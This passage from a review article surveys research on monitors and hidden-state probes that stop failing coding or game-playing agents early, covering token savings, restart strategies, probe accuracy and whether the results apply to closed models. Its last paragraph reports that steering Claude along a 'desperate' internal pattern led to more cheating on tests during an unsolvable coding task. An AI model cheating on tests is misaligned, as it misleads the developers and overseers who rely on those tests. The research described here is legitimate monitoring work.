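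*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported larger savings on Verified with a monitor of only 0.6 billion parameters. The monitor saved 15 to 20% of tokens across four models, including the closed Gemini 3 Flash, with thresholds meant to stop about 5% of successful runs. It saved 20.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Stopping on length alone, without reading what the agent had done, saved 11.4%, more than half as much. An adapted version of *AgentStop* (2026), which uses signals such as token probabilities, saved 12.5%.

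Restarting a stopped attempt helps mainly when the new attempt can use the earlier work. With a looser threshold, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% by offering the new attempt the edits from the old one, while restarting from scratch gave 66.8%. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed restarts from scratch at 20,000 tokens, under shared token limits, and found that letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower cost in 216 of 224 configurations.

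In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden states of agents playing TextCraft, a crafting game, and using WebShop, a simulated shop, rather than writing code. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, and the system stops the run if the probe's score passes a threshold. The researchers chose the six thresholds together so that the system would let about 90% of successful runs finish. In replayed runs, this saved up to 60% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 55% on WebShop.

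The probes were informative from the first round, when the agent's behavior gave almost no indication of whether it would succeed. But their AUCs were calculated across all tasks together, so they may mostly reflect how hard each task was. If so, a developer could save more by not starting the hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data would allow a comparison between runs of the same task.

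Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs to help a coding agent solve more tasks. They replayed Laguna's runs under fixed token budgets, with simulated monitors that acted after five turns. The agent solved more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested on real runs had within-task AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

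Choosing tasks well helped much more. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 53 tasks when it worked through the full set in turn and 162 when the tokens were allocated using Laguna's success rates. The allocation also relied on each task's average token use, which a developer with new tasks would have to estimate.

*EarlyEval* (2026) makes evaluation cheaper by ending benchmark runs once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence. TACT, a method in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), instead adjusts the run while it continues by steering the agent's hidden states. It improved results on coding benchmarks by 2 to 7% over running the agent normally, but it concerns the agent's working habits more than the correctness of its code.

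### Which models the evidence covers

Public experiments that use hidden states to predict whether code is correct cover models from 1.3 billion parameters (the smaller DeepSeek Coder in the OPENIA experiments) to 35 billion (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). The probes on 70-billion-parameter models described in earlier sections predicted the difficulty of contest problems or the accuracy of factual answers, not whether the model's own code worked. The monitors for Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash use text rather than hidden states.

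Silva and colleagues expect to find the same signals in frontier models but say this remains to be shown. Their own results give reason for caution, because the AUCs for full correctness differ by 0.10 between their two models, Laguna and Qwen, which are almost the same size. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work.

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which customers of a closed model don't have. Vaughan writes that the agent study has immediate implications for users of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but they can't apply the study's probes to OpenAI's closed models. They would have to rely on tests or text-based monitors instead.

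The companies that own closed models can read their hidden states. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotion concepts and found a pattern for each in its internal activations. The Decoder reports that the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger as Claude repeatedly failed a coding task that it could not solve legitimately, and that steering the model along this pattern led to more cheating on tests. This shows that a developer can monitor such signals inside a large closed model during coding work. However, the pattern is not a correctness probe, and the failed attempts were already in Claude's context.
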